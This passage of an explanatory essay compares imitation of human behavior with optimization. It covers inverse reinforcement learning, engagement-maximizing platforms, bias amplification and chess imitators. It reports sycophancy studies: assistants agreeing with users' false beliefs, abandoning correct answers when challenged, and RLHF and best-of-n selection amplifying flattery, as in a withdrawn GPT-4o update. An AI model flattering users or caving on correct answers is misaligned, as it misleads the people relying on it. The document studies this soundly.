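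Ordinary curation is therefore mild optimization. It can still select for a flawed proxy, such as customer ratings, but the distortion is limited. If a company keeps the 10% of letters that customers rated highest, for example, at most one in 1,000 of those letters can contain the clerk's false promises.

Curated human data has another advantage, which the KL divergence doesn't measure. Every example is something a person did. Suppose an imperfect imitator deletes customer records in one output out of 1,000, although people never do. Filtering the human data can't produce an example of deletion. In self-training, the examples come from the imitator, so a score that happens to favor deletion could raise the share of outputs with deletions from 0.1% to 1% after one round of keeping the top 10%, and to 100% after three.

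These limits assume that the people being recorded don't respond to the filter. If a company pays contractors only for accepted demonstrations, the contractors will learn what gets accepted and write more of it. Each new batch then acts like a new generation, and demonstrations that pass because of a weakness in the company's test can become more common, much as in the grader example.

Text and images from the web raise a similar problem, because they already include the outputs of earlier models. Ferbach and colleagues describe how users of the image generator Midjourney see four versions of a picture and choose one to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB contains only the enlarged images. A developer who trains on such data without filtering it is still imitating selected outputs, and may not know how many rounds of selection they went through.

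## Does imitation reproduce or amplify the gap between what people do and what they value?

Even a complete, unfiltered record of human behavior shows what people do, which isn't always what they want to do. People put off work they care about, praise a friend's bad poem and make mistakes they would correct if they noticed them. Log-loss training teaches a model to predict these acts like any others. If the model imitates people exactly and its outputs are plainly sampled, it therefore procrastinates, flatters and errs as often as they do in the same situations.

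A developer might try to improve on imitation by working out what people value and building a system to pursue it. This works if the developer gets the values right. Suppose a writer starts her reports on the day before the deadline 70% of the time and regrets it. An imitator would also start late 70% of the time, but a system that wrongly concluded that she prefers to start late and maximized that preference would start late every time.

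### One habit under several procedures

Suppose people who value honesty still give a flattering reply 20% of the time when someone shows them a piece of writing. The table compares what happens when a developer uses an exact imitator of these people in different ways. The last column repeats the calculation for people who flatter 60% of the time.

| Procedure | Flattery if people flatter 20% of the time | Flattery if people flatter 60% of the time |
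|---|---|---|
| Sample one reply | 20% | 60% |
| Best of 8, with a grader that always prefers flattery | 83% | 99.9% |
| Best of 8, with a grader that always prefers honesty | 0.0003% | 1.7% |
| Always give the commoner kind of reply | 0% | 100% |

If 20% of replies are flattering, the chance that at least one of eight is flattering is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. With best-of-8, where a grader picks one of eight replies, the outcome depends mostly on the grader. A system that always gives the more common kind of reply would never flatter if a minority of human replies were flattering, and would always flatter if a majority were. A change in the human rate from 49% to 51% would therefore change the system's rate from 0% to 100%.

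The single most likely reply may not be of the most common kind. Suppose people flatter 20% of the time and are honest the rest of the time. Half of the flattering replies are exactly "I love it!", while the honest ones are spread evenly over 1,000 wordings. Then "I love it!" has a probability of 10%, and each honest wording has a probability of 0.08%. A system that searches for the single most likely reply would flatter every time, even though 80% of people's replies are honest.

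### Why behavior doesn't reveal values

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a person's reward function, or values, from their behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behavior alone doesn't determine those values. The paper describes a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", which turns the reward function into actions and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function.

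At least four explanations fit someone who flatters 20% of the time:

| What the person values | How they act on it | What a perfect maximizer of that value would do |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | They lapse 20% of the time | Never flatter |
| Flattery | They lapse 80% of the time | Always flatter |
| Nothing | They would act this way whatever they valued | Anything |
| Doing exactly what they do | They never lapse | Flatter exactly when they do |

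All four explanations predict the same behavior, so they have the same log-loss, and observing the person further can't distinguish them. An imitator doesn't have to choose among them. In effect, it follows the last one, which describes human values poorly but reproduces human behavior.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. Reversing both the values and the planner in a sensible explanation produces the same behavior and takes only a few extra instructions. The last two explanations in the table are also close to the shortest possible, because they need little beyond a description of the behavior.

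A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the size of every human bias. In one cited experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture.

To infer values, a developer therefore has to add assumptions that observation can't supply, about what people value or what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People must share some of them, since they often agree about who is making a mistake. But their judgments also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions they're asked.

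A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each action with probability proportional to e^value. If people flatter 20% of the time, the assumption implies that they value honesty more than flattery by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 units, so a system that maximizes the inferred value never flatters. If they flatter 60% of the time, it implies that they value flattery more by about 0.4 units, so the system always flatters. The system therefore always gives the more common kind of reply, which eliminates a lapse that people make less than half the time but makes it universal if they make it more than half the time.

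Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier worst-case theorem. For any policy, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy under any reward function. This applies to an imitator's policy too, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer imitation. The better argument for imitation is that people already live with the results of human behavior and know roughly how bad they are. That argument is weaker in unfamiliar situations, which are one of the main reasons researchers want to infer values.

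### Engagement as evidence of enjoyment

Online platforms infer on a large scale what people value from what they do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare them to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host might think the guest wants more and refill the bowl, when the guest wishes someone would take it away. The platform in their model is trying to make its users happy, so any harm comes from mistaken inference rather than greed.

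Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and the model takes the thoughtful side's preferences as the user's real ones. With probability p, an item such as a video appeals to the impulsive side, and the user goes on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, the thoughtful side decides whether to stay. After each item, the thoughtful side is still interested with probability q. While it is interested, an item is worth v on average, and the time it takes is worth W. The expected number of items watched, T, and the expected net benefit to the user, S, are

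T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The last term in each formula covers the items the user watches after losing interest. If S would be negative, the thoughtful side stays away from the platform. The table uses v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Chance that an item appeals to the impulsive side (p) | Items watched | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
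| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that chooses p to maximize viewing settles at about 0.909, where users watch the most and gain nothing. Until users quit, the changes look like improvements in every measurement of viewing time.

Maximizing engagement isn't always so harmful. If a platform can raise only the quality of its items, viewing and benefit increase together. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content whose value, v, increases with how tempting it is, p. If v = 2 + 2p, the net benefit climbs from 10 at p = 0 to about 22 at p = 0.78, then falls to zero at p = 0.97, where users watch about 39 items. A platform that measures only viewing time can't tell where the benefit starts to fall. These results come from a simplified model with no data from real users.

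An exact imitator of a human editor who chooses items with p = 0.5 keeps p at 0.5, so users still gain 9. Copying the viewer is less attractive. At p = 0.9, she watches 19 items on average, 9 of them after losing interest, so an imitator that made her choices for her would also waste about 47% of its viewing. If it also learned from a second viewer, who has p = 0 and watches 10 items per visit, about two-thirds of the recorded views would be the first viewer's, because an unwanted habit that prolongs activity also produces more training data.

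### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false belief. Researchers can compare imitation with optimization by measuring sycophancy in a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and measuring it again after preference training.

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, gave models multiple-choice questions from fictional users who first described their own opinions. The largest models, with 52 billion parameters, chose the answer that matched the user's view more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and language research. Base models did this about as often as models with preference training. People often write to others who share their views, so a model that predicts human text well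 might well predict agreement. But the blogger nostalgebraist reran part of the test on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no such sycophancy.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained on human feedback. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user questioned its answers. The accuracy of Meta's LLaMA 2 assistant fell by up to 27% when a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer.

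The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared. They had GPT-4 describe each pair using 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and used these to predict which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also raised the probability that people would prefer a reply, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

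Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model used to train Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the system became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, it repeated such mistakes more often, and its feedback on users' work became more biased. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had probably contributed.

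Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why the direction varies. Let g be 1 for a sycophantic reply and 0 for any other, and let U be the share of the starting model's replies that score no higher than a given reply. If no two replies have the same score, picking the best of n changes the rate of sycophancy by

n × Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹),

where Cov is the covariance over the starting model's replies. It is positive when sycophantic replies are overrepresented near the top of the ranking. In the flattery example with n = 8, it gives an increase of 63 percentage points, from 20% to 83%.

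Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using prompts in which a user stated a false belief or challenged an answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of n replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

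Together, these opposite effects can make flattery fall and then rise as the number of samples grows. Suppose a model flatters 20% of the time, and its reward model always scores flattery above honesty on 35% of prompts and always below it on the rest. The rate of flattery falls to 15% for best-of-2, then rises to 21% for best-of-4 and 29% for best-of-8. A developer who tested only best-of-2 would conclude that selection reduces flattery.

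The direction can also change on a single prompt, depending on the strength of the KL penalty used in reinforcement learning. Suppose honest replies always score 1, while flattering replies score 0 nine times out of ten and 3 otherwise, so honest replies score higher on average. With a penalty weight of 2, the best policy flatters 17% of the time. With a weight of 0.5, it flatters 58% of the time, because it puts much more probability on the few flattering replies that score 3.

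Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward for replies that agree with a false belief by just enough to keep sycophancy at the starting model's rate. In the example with a penalty of 0.5, subtracting 0.86 from the reward for every flattering reply brings flattery back to 20%. If the starting model imitates people exactly, this restores the human rate but doesn't lower it. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and the policy might learn to exploit the detector's errors. The researchers haven't tested how well the method works in practice.

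They also conjecture that rewards favor agreement more when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the replies, since that person may hold the false belief. Ratings from ordinary chatbot users have this weakness. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The update used such ratings, and OpenAI soon withdrew it because the model had become too flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

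In a longer account, OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". On this account, the new reward encouraged flattery that the main one had restrained. OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

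### Two kinds of deference

Newer measurements suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured different behaviors. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at stages from the base model to the released assistant. They used multiple-choice questions to measure whether a model's answer changed and how far its probabilities moved.

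Every base model already shifted its answers toward claims in the prompt, more so when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Some of this shift has nothing to do with the speaker's credibility, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's recommendation.

By contrast, the base models mostly kept their correct answers when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". All the later versions gave up correct answers more often than their base models did. Even on the fifth of questions where they had been most confident, the released models gave up between 6% and 52% of their correct answers.

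Imitation could also be a cause, alongside reward optimization, because later training usually begins with imitating demonstrated replies. In the Tülu-3 family, the model was most likely to back down after this stage, and training on preferences then reduced the problem. In the OLMo-2 family, the problem grew at every stage. Perhaps the demonstrations contained many polite apologies for real mistakes and few examples of someone defending a correct answer. Yao and colleagues say they can't tell from their study which part of the training was responsible.

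They also warn against treating a low rate of changed answers as resistance to flattery. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts it by more than the original answer's lead. If a claim reduces that lead by 2 units of log-odds, a model with a lead of 1 changes its answer and a model with a lead of 3 doesn't, although the claim affected both equally. Later training made the models much more confident, so they often changed fewer answers in response to a claim in the prompt, even though they gave the claim no less weight.

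The main experiments used only two-turn conversations and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they didn't include models that reason before they answer. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticizes sycophancy research more generally for not testing how people perceive the replies. Deferring to an expert, for example, can be sensible rather than sycophantic.

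These experiments show that prediction alone can produce a model that defers to users. They can't show whether it defers as often as people do, because none of them measured how often the people who wrote the training text would have deferred in the same situations.

### When imitation amplifies a tendency

Training can amplify a human tendency even without a grader. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao et al., 2017) studied systems that label the activity in a photograph and the people involved. In the training data, the cook was a man in 33% of cooking pictures, but the trained system labeled the cook as a man in only 16% of the cooking pictures in the test set.

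A system that always gives the label with the highest score can exaggerate an imbalance in its data. Suppose half of a set of pictures show clearly whether the cook is a man or a woman, the other half give no clue, and 33% of the cooks in each half are men. The system labels every cook in the unclear pictures a woman, so it labels only about 17% of all cooks as men. A system that samples its labels in proportion to their probability gets the overall share right, at 33%. But on the unclear pictures, the first system is right 67% of the time and the second only 56%. A developer who selects for accuracy on individual pictures will therefore choose the first system, even though it understates the share of men.

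Zhao and colleagues required the overall proportions of labels to stay close to those in the training data, which reduced the amplification by 40 to 48% on two tasks with almost no loss of accuracy.

The distortion can grow if a model's outputs become part of the next model's training data. Suppose people flatter 60% of the time, and half of each new dataset comes from people while the other half comes from the previous model. If each model copies its data exactly and the developer uses plain sampling, flattery stays at 60%, apart from random variation. If the developer instead samples at a temperature of 0.5, the first model flatters 69% of the time, and flattery in the next dataset rises to 65%. After more rounds, the datasets settle at 75% flattery and the models at 90%.

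Taori and Hashimoto studied such loops in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), with experiments on image classification, labeling people's roles in pictures, and text generation. They found less amplification when a model's outputs behaved more like samples from its training data. Plain sampling limits amplification even when people's original behavior is bad, so it stabilizes the gap between behavior and values but doesn't close it.

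### When imitators outperform their demonstrators

Sharpening can also shrink the gap. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict moves in games by human chess players rated up to 1000, and another in games by players rated up to 1300. At a low temperature, both models played at about a 1500 level, better than anyone whose games they had learned from.

The likely reason is that different players make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the others divide evenly among six bad ones. Plain sampling finds the best move 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature favors the most common move, much like a vote among the players, so a temperature of 0.5 raises this to 73% and a temperature near zero raises it to almost 100%.

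Plain sampling can't outperform the best player when every player is equally represented in every position, because the expected result of a move is then the average over the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at low temperatures can remove this limit. FAR.AI's claim that imitation "maxes out at around human performance" is therefore more accurate for plain sampling than for imitation in general.

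The vote fails when most people make the same mistake. If 60% of players fall into a trap, a model at a temperature near zero falls into it every time. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, didn't play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because the games had too little variety.

Scattered mistakes, such as typing errors and miscalculations, are good candidates for this kind of correction. Procrastination, flattery and popular misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA, are worse candidates because many people share them.

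### Is a constant rate of error safe?

A critic can object that people's error rates are tolerable only for the number and mix of cases that people handle. An imitator may handle far more cases, or a different mix.

Suppose people flatter in 5% of professional conversations and 50% of conversations with friends, and the training data are two-thirds professional conversations and one-third conversations with friends. People then flatter in 20% of the training conversations. If users treat the imitator as a friend in 80% of conversations, it flatters in 41% of conversations, even though it matches the human rate in both kinds.

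People also rely on each other to catch mistakes. Suppose a pharmacist mislabels one bottle in 10,000 and a colleague catches 99% of these errors, so that one mislabeled bottle in a million reaches a patient. If a company replaces the pharmacist with an exact imitator and dismisses the colleague because the machine is "as good as a pharmacist", patients get 100 times as many mislabeled bottles. The imitator makes errors no more often than the pharmacist did, but no one is there to catch them.

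Plain sampling preserves the benefit of getting a second opinion. If five people each independently flatter 60% of the time, all five will flatter the same writer only about 8% of the time, and the same is true of five independent samples from an exact imitator. Asking again doesn't help with a system that always gives the more common kind of reply, because it flatters every time.

The objection defeats any claim that human error rates are safe in themselves. It is a weaker reason to replace imitation with optimization, because optimization reduces errors only if the developer can recognize them. In arithmetic or programming, a reliable test can often detect errors, and selecting answers that pass may bring the error rate far below the human one. Flattery is harder to judge. If a model imitates people who flatter 20% of the time, and a grader always prefers either flattery or honesty on a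 given prompt, choosing the grader's favorite of eight responses reduces flattery only if the grader prefers flattery on fewer than 24% of prompts. The public reward models tested by Shapira and colleagues favored agreement on 30 to 40% of prompts, although their preferences weren't absolute and the prompts were designed to elicit this preference.
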